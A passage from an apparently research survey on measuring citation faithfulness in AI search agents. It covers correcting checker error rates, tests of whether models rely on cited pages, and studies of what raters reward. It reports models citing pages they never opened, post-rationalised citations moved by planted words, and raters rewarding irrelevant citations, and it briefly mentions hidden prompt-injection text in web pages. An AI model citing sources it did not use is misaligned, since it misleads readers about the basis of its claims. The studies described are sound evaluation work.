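Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that grade answers.

Suppose a checker flags 20 percent of an agent's citations. Its sensitivity is 0.78, like that of Naboulsi's checker, and its specificity is assumed to be 0.90. Then

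*e* = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.78 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.68 ≈ 15%

Among 1,000 citations, about 147 are bad, and the checker flags 115 of them. It also flags 85 of the 853 good ones, so more than two fifths of its 200 flags are false alarms.

The measured rate of bad citations can also be too low. With this checker, false alarms and missed errors cancel out when the true rate is about 31 percent. If half the citations were bad, the checker would flag only 44 percent. An imperfect checker therefore narrows the measured differences between systems, because it makes good ones look worse and bad ones look better.

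The result is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. If it were 0.95 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be 21 percent, and if it were 0.85, the rate would be 8 percent. Lee and colleagues therefore include the uncertainty about the checker in the margin of error. Leaving out their small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *e*)² × *sp*(1 − *sp*)/*g* + *e*² × *se*(1 − *se*)/*b*] / (*se* + *sp* − 1)²

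where *se* and *sp* are the sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of citations in the audit, and *g* and *b* are the numbers of good and bad citations that people labelled to test the checker. With 1,000 citations in the audit and 100 labelled citations of each kind, the 95 percent interval around 15 percent runs from about 6 to 23 percent. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labelling more good citations would help more than checking more of the agent's answers.

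### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a checker that guesses at random. As a checker approaches that point, small errors in its estimated accuracy produce large errors in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a related problem with a checker for AI agents that handle transactions. If a checker misses most faults, a report of no faults puts no useful limit on the true rate. In the paper's illustration, a checker catches about a fifth of faults and reports a fault rate of 10 percent, and the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 percent.

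The correction also fails when the test citations differ from those in the audit. On the test claims used by Goo and colleagues, DeBERTa passed only 25 percent of good citations, so on similar material it should flag at least about three quarters of all citations. On the real answers it flagged 18 percent. The formula then gives a true error rate of about −260 percent, and the rates for the other two checkers are also negative. The sentences in the answers were probably much closer to their sources in wording than the test claims were, which would make support easier to recognise. The mismatch also weakens the conclusion that most of the strict checkers' flags on the real answers were false alarms, because the false-alarm rates come from the test claims.

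*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends testing a checker on items sampled in the same way as those it will assess. For a search agent, that means labelling a random sample of the agent's own citations. Naboulsi's results suggest spreading the sample over the whole run, in case the checker changes.

Even with a random sample, the formula treats the human labels as correct. If the labellers disagree as much as those in the competition did, the corrected rate mostly reflects how strict one group of labellers was.

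The most serious problem for comparisons is a checker that errs more on one system than on another. Suppose two agents both have a true error rate of 15 percent, but the second cites long pages on which the checker often misses the relevant passage. The checker's sensitivity is 0.78 for both agents, but its specificity is 0.90 for the first and 0.80 for the second.

| | First agent | Second agent |
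|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15% | 15% |
| Measured error rate | 20.2% | 28.7% |
| Corrected with the first agent's specificity | 15% | 27.5% |
| Corrected with its own specificity | 15% | 15% |

Applying one correction to both agents widens a false gap from 8.5 to 12.5 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case with real data in which a checker ranked two language models in the wrong order. Gemma 3 answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5, but a third model, acting as the checker, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval that excluded a tie. Correcting each model separately removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

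Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts with the error rate that people find in a random sample from one system, then adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the checker's results on the full set and on the sample. The worse the checker is, the smaller the adjustment, so with a very poor checker the estimate is close to the human result. In the biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, about three times the true gap.

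Fiedler recommends measuring the checker's sensitivity and specificity separately for each system and reporting them with their margins of error. If these rates clearly differ between systems, a shared correction is indefensible. Measuring them separately makes comparisons laborious, because every new agent needs its own human labels, which automatic checkers are largely meant to avoid.

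## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

Even a perfect check of whether a page supports a claim cannot show that the model relied on the page, because the result is the same whether the model took the claim from the page or already had it in memory. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls support "corroborative" attribution and reliance "contributive" attribution.

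Most tests of reliance change something the model reads, keep the rest the same and run the model again.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting | Another passage gains a few words from the answer | The question and the passage that supports the claim | The citation moves to the passage with the planted words |
| Removal | The cited source disappears | The question and the other sources | The model is just as likely to make the claim |
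| Alteration | A fact in the cited source changes | Everything else | The model repeats the old fact and still cites the source |
| Trace | Nothing | The recorded run | The cited material never reached the model that wrote the claim |
| Presentation | The layout or order of the sources | The facts in them | The citations shift |

### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They gave it real user questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and proceeded in four steps:

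1. The model writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the doctored document among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the same phrase.

A bare phrase asserts nothing, so a model that chose citations for their content should ignore it. Command R+ repeated the old phrase in its new answer 63 to 70 percent of the time. In those cases, it cited the doctored document 12 percent of the time (116 of 936) when the document was random, 57 percent when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else. The 116 citations are 9 percent of all 1,344 tests with random documents.

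The 57 percent is the share of tests in which a planted phrase misled one model. Ordinary documents contain no planted phrases, so the figure does not show how many ordinary citations are to sources the model did not rely on. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) misreports it as the share of citations in current systems that are post-rationalised, a mistake that the abstract by Wallat and colleagues makes easy.

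### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on smaller models and added a control. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. It received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a new citation had to replace the old one. The planted text was always the four consecutive words from the answer that had the most letters.

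In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

To score a test, they find the sentence in the new answer that shares the most words with the original claim, and check whether it cites the doctored passage. They then subtract the rate at which the model cites that passage with no words planted:

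attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

These are the results for the base model on Natural Questions, the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used:

| Where the words go | Cited with planted words | Cited without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer did not cite | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | 14.0 points |
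| A passage from a different question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | 10.8 points |
| A passage that the answer cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 points |

The last row uses a looser score, which counts a citation anywhere in the answer. On the study's four question sets, this score gives raw rates of 79 to 90 percent. These rates are high because the researchers selected passages that the answer already cited, and they are not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. The same selection makes the control rate 100 percent, so the attributable rate is negative. With the stricter score, which looks only at the sentence the words came from, the same test gives an attributable rate of 11 to 20 points.

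The control rate in the first row is zero for a similar reason. The researchers chose a passage that the answer had not cited, and removing the four words restored the original input exactly. The model always picked its most likely next word, so it reproduced the original answer. This control therefore doesn't test the effect of adding four unrelated words. Any small edit can change a model's output, and such changes could only raise the rate from zero. The last row suggests this matters, because 10 to 21 percent of cited passages lost all their citations after an edit that gave the model an extra reason to cite them.

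The test with a passage from a different question is more convincing. Swapping in an unrelated passage disturbs the input even without the planted words, but the four models in the study cited that passage in only 17 of 7,625 control runs. So nearly all of the 10.8 points must come from the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan's experiment supports the claim that four words can move about one citation in seven on questions about Wikipedia articles, which is narrower than their conclusion that those citations are unfaithful. The rate was 14.8 percent on HAGRID, another Wikipedia-based set, and 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, where questions have many answers. It was only 2.9 percent on RAGTruth, which uses ordinary web text and produces longer answers. Search agents mostly read web text, so the RAGTruth figure may be the most relevant to them.

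### Three search agents and their shared base model

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training for correct answers also improves citations by comparing the base model with three search agents that other teams had trained from it. Search-R1 and ReSearch were rewarded only for their answers. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its search, but none of the three was rewarded for its citations. The table gives attributable rates for words planted in a passage that the model retrieved but did not cite.

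| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Search-R1 and ReSearch did not differ significantly from the base model on any set. R-Search did worse on all four sets, but the difference was significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points (95 percent interval 1.2 to 4.8). The RAGTruth difference was not significant when the planted words went into a passage from a different question, or under the looser score.

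The study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, enough to halve the base rate of 14 percent. On Natural Questions, the interval for Search-R1 runs from 6.9 points better than the base model to 4.2 points worse. The results therefore rule out a dramatic improvement, but they don't support Khan and Bhuyan's claim that this training teaches a model "nothing about citing honestly".

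The agents also could not search, although they had been trained to. Every model received the same five passages, which makes the comparison fair, but an agent that chooses its own queries may keep better track of where it found information. The unfamiliar format probably affected which answers the researchers could score. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model, so the two models' scores are based on different sets of questions.

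The study also cannot isolate the effect of the rewards, because it has no model trained on the same data without them. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test during training and penalizing the model whenever a citation follows the planted words. But they always put the words at the end of a passage, so a model might avoid the penalty just by ignoring stray text there.

### Removing the cited source

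A more direct test is to delete the source and see whether the model still makes the claim. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for document *d* and claim *c*:

score(*d*, *c*) = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

If a model makes a claim with probability 0.80 when it has the page and 0.30 when it doesn't, the page scores 0.50. If the probability falls only to 0.79, the page made almost no difference. *Jevidence* (2026) explains that testing every source this way, which researchers call leave-one-out, takes one run per source plus one with all the sources in place. If each sentence on a few web pages counts as a source, that can mean hundreds of runs.

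Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the cost by removing many parts at once:

1. Split the sources into *n* parts, usually sentences.
2. Delete each part with a probability of one half, and calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement from what remains.
3. Repeat this with other random deletions, 32 times in total.
4. Fit a linear formula to the results, where *vᵢ* is 1 if part *i* was present and 0 if not:

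log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *wₙvₙ*

The weight *wᵢ* is the estimated influence of part *i*. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, so it can work with fewer runs than there are parts if only a few parts matter. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to identify the two sentences, out of 98, that were mainly responsible for the answer.

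The method calculates the probability of the same words each time, so it doesn't have to match two differently worded answers. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, which a closed product may not provide. It also takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the answer, although the same runs can be used to test every statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini.

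A low score doesn't always mean the model ignored the source. As with the capital of Germany, the model may have read the page but already known the fact. A statement can also depend on a source indirectly. If an answer says that someone was born in 1990 and is therefore 34, the method may find no source for the age, because the birth year is still in the previous sentence of the answer. Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one, for example by leaving "he" to refer to the wrong person.

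### When several pages contain the same fact

Removal also fails when another source repeats the fact. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in long documents such as company reports, where the text often restates the figures in a chart. In one of the two collections examined, the fact needed to answer about a fifth of the questions also appeared outside the location the benchmark treats as correct.

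They then gave four models six pages each, including a copy of the fact, and hid the text that contained it. The models still answered 76 to 94 percent of the questions they had originally got right when only the official location was hidden, but only 20 to 53 percent when every known copy was hidden. For 41 to 56 percent of the originally correct answers, hiding one location would have wrongly suggested that the answer did not depend on the document. Each model contributed only 25 to 32 originally correct answers, but the effect was large for all four.

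ContextCite had a similar problem because it divided the credit among copies of the same fact. When there was a copy, the official location received about a third of the score it got when the fact appeared only once. The combined score for all the copies was about the same as the score for that single appearance.

A possible remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing credit. Suppose pages A and B both contain a fact, and the model will report it if given either page. Removing one page changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. The Shapley value averages what each page adds over every order in which the pages could be added. Each page adds the fact only when it comes first, which is in half of the orders, so each scores ½. The exact calculation is impractical with many documents, so *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) proposes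 an approximation.

Equal credit doesn't show which page the model used, though it may be fair to the two publishers. If the model took the fact from A and never needed B, B would still score ½. Yuan and colleagues point out that no combination of deletions can identify the page the model used. Hiding every copy shows whether the answer depends on the fact being in the sources, but a citation implies that the fact came from one particular page.

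### Altering the source and questioning the model

Changing a fact in the source can be more informative than deleting it. Suppose a researcher edits the Wikipedia article on Claude Shannon to say he was born in 1918 instead of 1916. If the model writes 1918, it followed the article. If it writes 1916 and still cites the article, the citation is decorative, because the year came from somewhere else and the article no longer supports it. If it writes 1916 without citing the article, or mentions the conflict, its citations don't mislead the reader.

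The test needs controls, because a model may react to any edit. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) includes paraphrases and irrelevant insertions, which should leave the answer unchanged. It also edits values, scope and relationships, which should change both the answer and the cited passage. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies the idea to law by altering the authority a model names in its reasoning. A model can name a real and relevant authority that has no effect on its verdict.

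A model that follows an altered page can rely on that page, but it may not have done so when the page agreed with what it had learned in training. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on facts they could answer correctly without a document, and instructed them to use a relevant document over their own knowledge. The models answered "Tokyo" when a document named Tokyo as the capital of France, and "Paris" when the document was irrelevant. When the document correctly named Paris, the answer could have come from the document or from training.

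The researchers also asked each model whether its answer had come from the document or its own knowledge. A model might answer by comparing the document with what it wrote, which an outside checker could do just as well. To test for this, they edited the model's cache, which stores intermediate results that the model reads back as it writes. Replacing the stored document after the model had answered never changed its report of where the answer came from. Replacing the stored question and answer with those from a run that had the same wording but a different document changed the report every time.

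So in this experiment the report depended on something left over from producing the answer. This makes self-reports more interesting as evidence, but not necessarily accurate. The models output "document" when the document mentioned Paris, although they could have answered from memory. Afendulev and colleagues leave open whether the stored state records only that a supporting document was available.

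### Following the record

The simplest way to use an agent's log is to check whether the agent opened the pages it cites. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that GPT Luna 5.6 had opened 19 percent of the 496 documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 had opened only 2 percent of 1,458. Each model wrote most of its reports without opening any of the pages it cited.

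The agents may still have relied on some of the sources in that 81 or 98 percent of citations, because search results come with extracts, and an agent can take a fact from an extract without opening the page. But Luna's extracts had a median length of 585 characters, which leaves little room for qualifications that appear further down a page. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the full text of the documents they had cited, the share of conclusions that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29 to 23 percent for Luna and from 61 to 51 percent for Sonnet. Also telling the models to match each claim to the strength of its evidence cut the share to 12 percent for Luna and 25 percent for Sonnet.

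In systems with several agents, a citation can also go wrong on its way to the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems. In a typical one, some agents search, others write notes on the results, and an "orchestrator" compiles the report. The test compares each agent's output with what that agent received, and looks for four kinds of error:

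- the agent's inputs do not support the sentence;
- they support it, but only through material that had no citation;
- the inputs had citations, but the agent dropped them all;
- the agent kept some citations but not enough to support the sentence.

The method starts from each faulty sentence in the final report and works backwards until it finds an agent that made an error. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, it traced 84.7 percent of the errors to the orchestrator, and about 70 percent of those errors concerned citations. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 31 percent of its sampled sentences, compared with 71 percent for the agents that wrote notes.

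Part of this contrast arises because the method stops at the first error it finds, and the orchestrator is the last agent to handle the text. If a note-taker omits a citation and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7 percent therefore better indicates where a developer could catch errors than where they begin. Human annotators agreed with the method's label for 76 percent of 50 sentences.

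Hirsch and colleagues tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the sources instead of notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Each raised citation recall from 64.5 percent by about 5 points. Those gains are uncertain because the test used 50 questions and the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. The extracts also raised citation precision from 88 to 94 percent, which is stronger evidence that they helped.

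Traces are most useful for ruling out reliance on a source. If no passage from a page reached the agent that wrote the sentence, directly or through another agent's notes, that agent cannot have taken the claim from the page. Evidence that a passage did reach the agent shows only that the agent could have used it.

### How a page's presentation affects its citations

When two pages both support a claim, an agent may cite either. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether the choice depends on the pages' order or formatting. They had a GPT-5.4 agent research 129 everyday questions and saved everything it read. They then found 113 pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. For each pair, they replayed the saved session up to the final answer, changing only the order of the two pages or the format of one of them, which appeared either as continuous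 prose or with headings, lists and tables.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer on average, with a 95 percent interval from 0.20 to 0.84, while the other document in the pair lost almost no citations. The effect on whether the document was cited at all was less clear, at 4.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4. The formatting may not be the cause, because the two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh changed only the layout, the results were inconsistent.

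A document's position in the search results affected citation much less than the original sessions suggest. In those sessions, the agent cited 85.1 percent of the documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8 percent of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. Moving the same document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points in the main experiment and had no measured effect (0.0 points) in a second set of pairs. Search engines put better pages first, which probably explains much of the original gap.

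Selvam and Ghosh measure which source gets the visible credit, and do not claim to measure reliance. A model may find a structured page easier to use and so rely on it more. Selvam and Ghosh also reran some of the replays unchanged, and in 15 percent of cases the model switched between citing a document and not citing it. So in any test that compares two runs, a citation that disappears after a page is edited may have disappeared for some other reason. Researchers need several runs with the edit and several without.

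### Objections to testing reliance

One objection to the planting test is that a model citing the doctored passage may just be following instructions. The passage does contain the planted words, and Khan and Bhuyan's prompt told the models to answer only from the passages. The researchers acknowledge this, but nobody has checked by hand how many of the flagged citations could be explained this way.

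Obedience is a poor explanation for the Heath Ledger case. The model preferred an unrelated plot summary ending in the fragment "Heath Ledger plays the" to an article that answered the question. But four words can sometimes make up almost all of a short claim, and then the doctored passage does support it. To separate these cases, researchers could have a checker read each doctored passage, then count only those that still fail to support the claim.

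That would not fully answer the objection, because the model may have used the cited page in the first run and the planted words in the second. The planting test is good evidence that wording alone can attract a citation, which fits the name-matching that van Dort and Heuss found inside a small model. But it is weak evidence of how many ordinary citations are to pages the model did not use.

A broader objection is that reliance doesn't matter as long as the cited page supports the claim. This is largely right for a reader who opens the page, because a supporting page the model didn't use is more helpful than a page it used and misread. Khan and Bhuyan argue that post-rationalisation defeats a careful reader's check, but this is true only when the page contains the claim's words without supporting it.

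Reliance on the source matters more when the facts may change. Suppose a safety agency updates the recommended dose of a drug on its website. A system that relies on the page will give the new dose, while one that answers from memory and then looks for a supporting page may give the old dose and cite an outdated page. *The Deterministic Horizon* argues that trust depends on whether the output would change if a cited document were unavailable. This standard makes sense for prices, news and medical guidance, but it is too strict as a general rule, since an answer about the capital of Germany shouldn't depend on a single page.

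Knowing which sources a model relied on also helps when investigating a wrong answer. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page to manipulate the models that read it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of attack, and their method ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95 percent of the time. A citation chosen because it supports the answer could instead point to a harmless page that agrees with the manipulated answer. If a model has misread a page, a test of influence can identify the sentence it misread, even though a search for supporting sources may find nothing.

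## What raters reward in a cited answer

Training on raters' choices can encourage decorative citations only if raters reward them. The two largest studies of votes on cited answers have conflicting results on whether more citations help an answer win.

### How votes become coefficients

Both studies use the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It has the same form as the reward-model formula, but with a strength for each competitor instead of a score for each answer. To study citations, researchers add a term for the difference between the two answers:

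P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *s*_A − *s*_B + β(*x*_A − *x*_B)

Here *s* is the general strength of the model that wrote the answer, *x* is a feature of the answer, such as its number of citations, and β is the feature's coefficient. A program finds the strengths and coefficients that make the observed votes most likely. A positive β means answers with more of the feature win more often than the two models' strengths alone would predict.

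Suppose two models are equally strong and answer A has one more unit of a feature whose β is 0.2. Answer A's chance of winning is then 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55 percent. For small coefficients, the gain over 50 percent is about β/4. The gain is smaller when one model is stronger, so a model that would otherwise win 70 percent of the time would win 74 percent.

### Public votes in Search Arena

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a public website. Visitors typed a question, saw answers from two anonymous search models side by side, and could vote for one. In seven weeks, the site gathered 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes from users in 136 countries.

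The table converts the main coefficients into the chance of winning against an equally strong model. The researchers normalised the differences between answers, so one unit is not one extra citation. It is probably one standard deviation, a typical gap between two answers.

| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% |
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% |
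| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 | 56.8% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% |
| Citations to technology sites | 0.073 | 51.8% |
| Citations to Wikipedia | −0.071 | 48.2% |

The number of citations mattered most to raters when a question asked for analysis, and had no significant effect when it asked for practical guidance. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that raters disliked Wikipedia citations because its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for news.

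The figures for supporting and irrelevant citations come from a smaller analysis of about 800 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into claims, paired each claim with the page cited for it, and judged whether the page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Contradicting citations had no significant effect on votes, but irrelevant ones were associated with almost as many extra wins as supporting ones. The researchers conclude that users "do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations".

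That claim is stronger than the data support. Even if all 800 conversations supplied a vote, each coefficient would have a margin of error of at least 0.14, so raters could substantially prefer supporting citations despite the near-tie. The two coefficients may also use different units. If one unit is four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, nearly equal coefficients would mean that a single irrelevant citation is associated with a larger gain than a single supporting one.

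The label "irrelevant" also covers very different cases. The researchers read some of them and found invented connections, loosely related sources, and claims that differed only subtly from the cited page. A voter could miss a subtle difference even after opening the page. Any mistakes by Gemini would mix the two groups further and bring their coefficients closer together.

Length is a bigger problem, because answers with more cited claims of any kind are usually longer, and voters clearly favoured longer answers. Miroyan and colleagues do not appear to have held length constant when they estimated the effects of citations, so voters may have rewarded the extra text rather than the irrelevant citations. The researchers call their analysis "purely correlational rather than causal".

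### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found the opposite effect for the total number of citations. Most of their data came from a platform for scientific questions, described in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The platform's first phase involved 102 researchers. For each question, it retrieved 30 extracts from papers and gave them to two models, which each wrote a cited answer in plain text. Hou and colleagues used 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and the researcher preferred one.

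They separated the total number of citations from the variety of sources, which they measured as entropy:

variety = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

where *pᵢ* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites one of those papers four more times, it has twice as many citations but its variety falls to about 1.5. Eight papers cited once each would score 3.

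Hou and colleagues also analysed 169 expert comparisons from ResearchQA, another collection of scientific questions. The experts had doctoral-level training. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation lead added to an answer's chance of winning, with 95 percent intervals.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of sources | +1.8 (0.1 to 3.5) | +11.7 (5.3 to 18.0) |
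| Total citations | −3.5 (−5.3 to −1.8) | −6.5 (−12.9 to −0.05) |
| Length | −1.2 (−3.4 to 1.0) | +21.4 (13.9 to 29.0) |
| Content missing from the other answer | +4.2 (1.0 to 7.4) | −0.2 (−8.7 to 8.2) |
| Mismatches between citations and reference list | Not measured | −10.1 (−17.0 to −3.2) |

In SciArena, the age of the cited papers made no clear difference. In ResearchQA, experts penalised answers whose citation numbers did not match the reference list, a fault they could spot without opening any source.

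The ResearchQA effects look large, but all 169 comparisons were between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the analysis did not account for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer answers with more varied sources and the experts preferred it for some other reason, the analysis would wrongly attribute that preference to length and variety. The SciArena analysis covered 23 models and adjusted for their general strength, so its smaller effects are more trustworthy, though Hou and colleagues emphasise that they are still correlations.

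### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers counted. Miroyan and colleagues describe their measure as the number of cited sources. Hou and colleagues counted every citation and held variety constant, so an answer raises its count mostly by citing the same sources again. Both results would fit raters who like many sources but dislike repeated citations.

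This doesn't explain everything. Adding a new source to an answer usually raises both its variety and its total. Leading by one standard deviation on both would lower an answer's chance of winning by about 2 points in SciArena but raise it by about 5 in ResearchQA, so it is unclear whether experts reward an additional source.

Hou and colleagues also controlled for answer length and for how much of each answer's content was missing from the other, which they estimated with a program that compares the meaning of words. Longer answers that cover more material tend to have more citations, so without these controls, a preference for the content can look like a preference for citations.

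In SciArena, all systems worked from the same extracts, which removes search quality as another possible cause of raters' preferences. In Search Arena, each system ran its own searches, so an answer with more citations may have come from a better search. One Perplexity model won 57.6 percent of its comparisons at the medium retrieval setting and 63.9 percent at a higher setting, where it retrieved more text and cited more sources. The Search Arena analysis adjusts for each version's average strength, but not for how well its search went on a particular question.

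The raters and their questions differed too. Search Arena was open to anyone, and its questions ranged from shopping to creative writing. Researchers may know the cited papers by name and notice when several citations add little. They also saw citations in author-and-year form, and strings of names make sentences harder to read. The format can't be the whole explanation, since ResearchQA mostly used short numbers and total citations still had a negative effect there, though it was barely distinguishable from zero.

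The studies don't differ in whether raters could check the sources. Search Arena's links were clickable, and the annotators in both scientific datasets could consult the cited papers. Neither study reports how often raters did so.

Hou and colleagues provide the better evidence on whether citations themselves attract votes, because they hold more of the other factors constant. But Search Arena's raters and questions are much more like those of a company that trains a general search agent on its users' votes. Naboulsi's preference model, built on surface features of answers, also raises the question of what happens when agents are trained on such preferences.

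### Language models as raters

Expert votes are expensive, so developers often use language models to choose between answers. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four open models, showing each pair in both orders. Three were general models, and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained to judge answers. The table shows the effects in SciArena in percentage points. Effects in brackets are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

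| Rater | Variety of sources | Total citations | Length | Content missing from the other answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models favoured varied sources more strongly than the researchers did, but they didn't necessarily put more weight on citations. One model applies much the same standard every time, while 102 researchers have different tastes, which weakens any average effect. Gemma and Qwen gave variety slightly less weight relative to unique content than the researchers did.

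The three general models' preference for length is more worrying, because the researchers did not clearly share it. Skywork-Critic did not show this bias, but it penalised extra citations far more heavily than people did. In ResearchQA, its penalty for extra citations shrank to 2.3 points and was not significant. None of the four models significantly penalised mismatched citations in ResearchQA, although the human experts did.

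Zhao and colleagues found that their best model judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with researchers' votes only 65.1 percent of the time. People don't agree with each other much more often. In a check of 100 Search Arena comparisons, experts agreed with the original voters 68 percent of the time when ties were excluded.

Hou and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed only the citations. For each ResearchQA pair, they picked one answer at random and damaged its reference list, leaving the text alone. They then measured how much less often each model preferred it:

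- Giving the references future dates, giving them wrong past dates or scrambling the words in their titles lowered the preference by 6 to 20 points.
- Swapping the web addresses among the references lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for just two of the four models.

The models therefore react to the reference list itself. But of the kinds of damage, they noticed swapped addresses least, even though these would send a reader to the wrong page. They also penalised wrong past dates more than future ones, although a future date is obviously wrong. They could not open the links, so none of these reactions shows that they can tell whether a source supports a claim.

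### Which sentences people want cited

Raters may also care about where citations appear. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) showed people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence needed a citation more. Wikipedia's editors had already flagged each of these sentences for a problem, such as vagueness, bias or a missing medical source. After discarding broken sentences, Ando and Harada had 2,596 pairs, judged by 402 people in total.

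People most often wanted citations for medical statements, choosing them over vague sentences in 76 percent of comparisons and over biased sentences in 58 percent. Other differences were small. People chose sentences that were hard to understand over those with missing details 58 percent of the time, perhaps because they hoped the source would explain them.

Ando and Harada then gave the pairs to 11 language models. The closest match, DeepSeek, made the same choice as the human annotator 62.7 percent of the time, and the smallest model did no better than chance. The table, which leaves out the smallest model, shows how often people and models chose three kinds of sentence.

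| Kind of sentence | People | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "citation needed" by Wikipedia's editors | 58.7% | 60.4% (Command R+) | 74.8% (Llama 70B) |
| Contains a number | 61.9% | 48.0% (Mistral Small) | 61.6% (GPT-5) |
| Names a person | 51.7% | 41.3% (Llama 70B) | 51.2% (Claude Sonnet 4) |

Every model in the table chose the sentences marked "citation needed" more often than people did. The models did not see the editors' marks, but Ando and Harada suspect that the models had learned from Wikipedia which sentences tend to get them. The models also undervalued citations for numbers, although GPT-5 and Claude nearly matched people.

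According to the paper, people typically demand citations for names, but they chose sentences with names only 51.7 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Llama chose them 41.3 percent of the time, which is still clearly lower than people's rate.

Only one person judged each pair, so the study doesn't show how often two people would agree. If they would agree about two thirds of the time, DeepSeek's 62.7 percent would be close to the best possible score. The sentences are also unusual because editors had found fault with all of them. The study shows where people would put a citation if they had to choose, but not whether they would vote for an answer with a citation there.

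### Experiments that vary the citations

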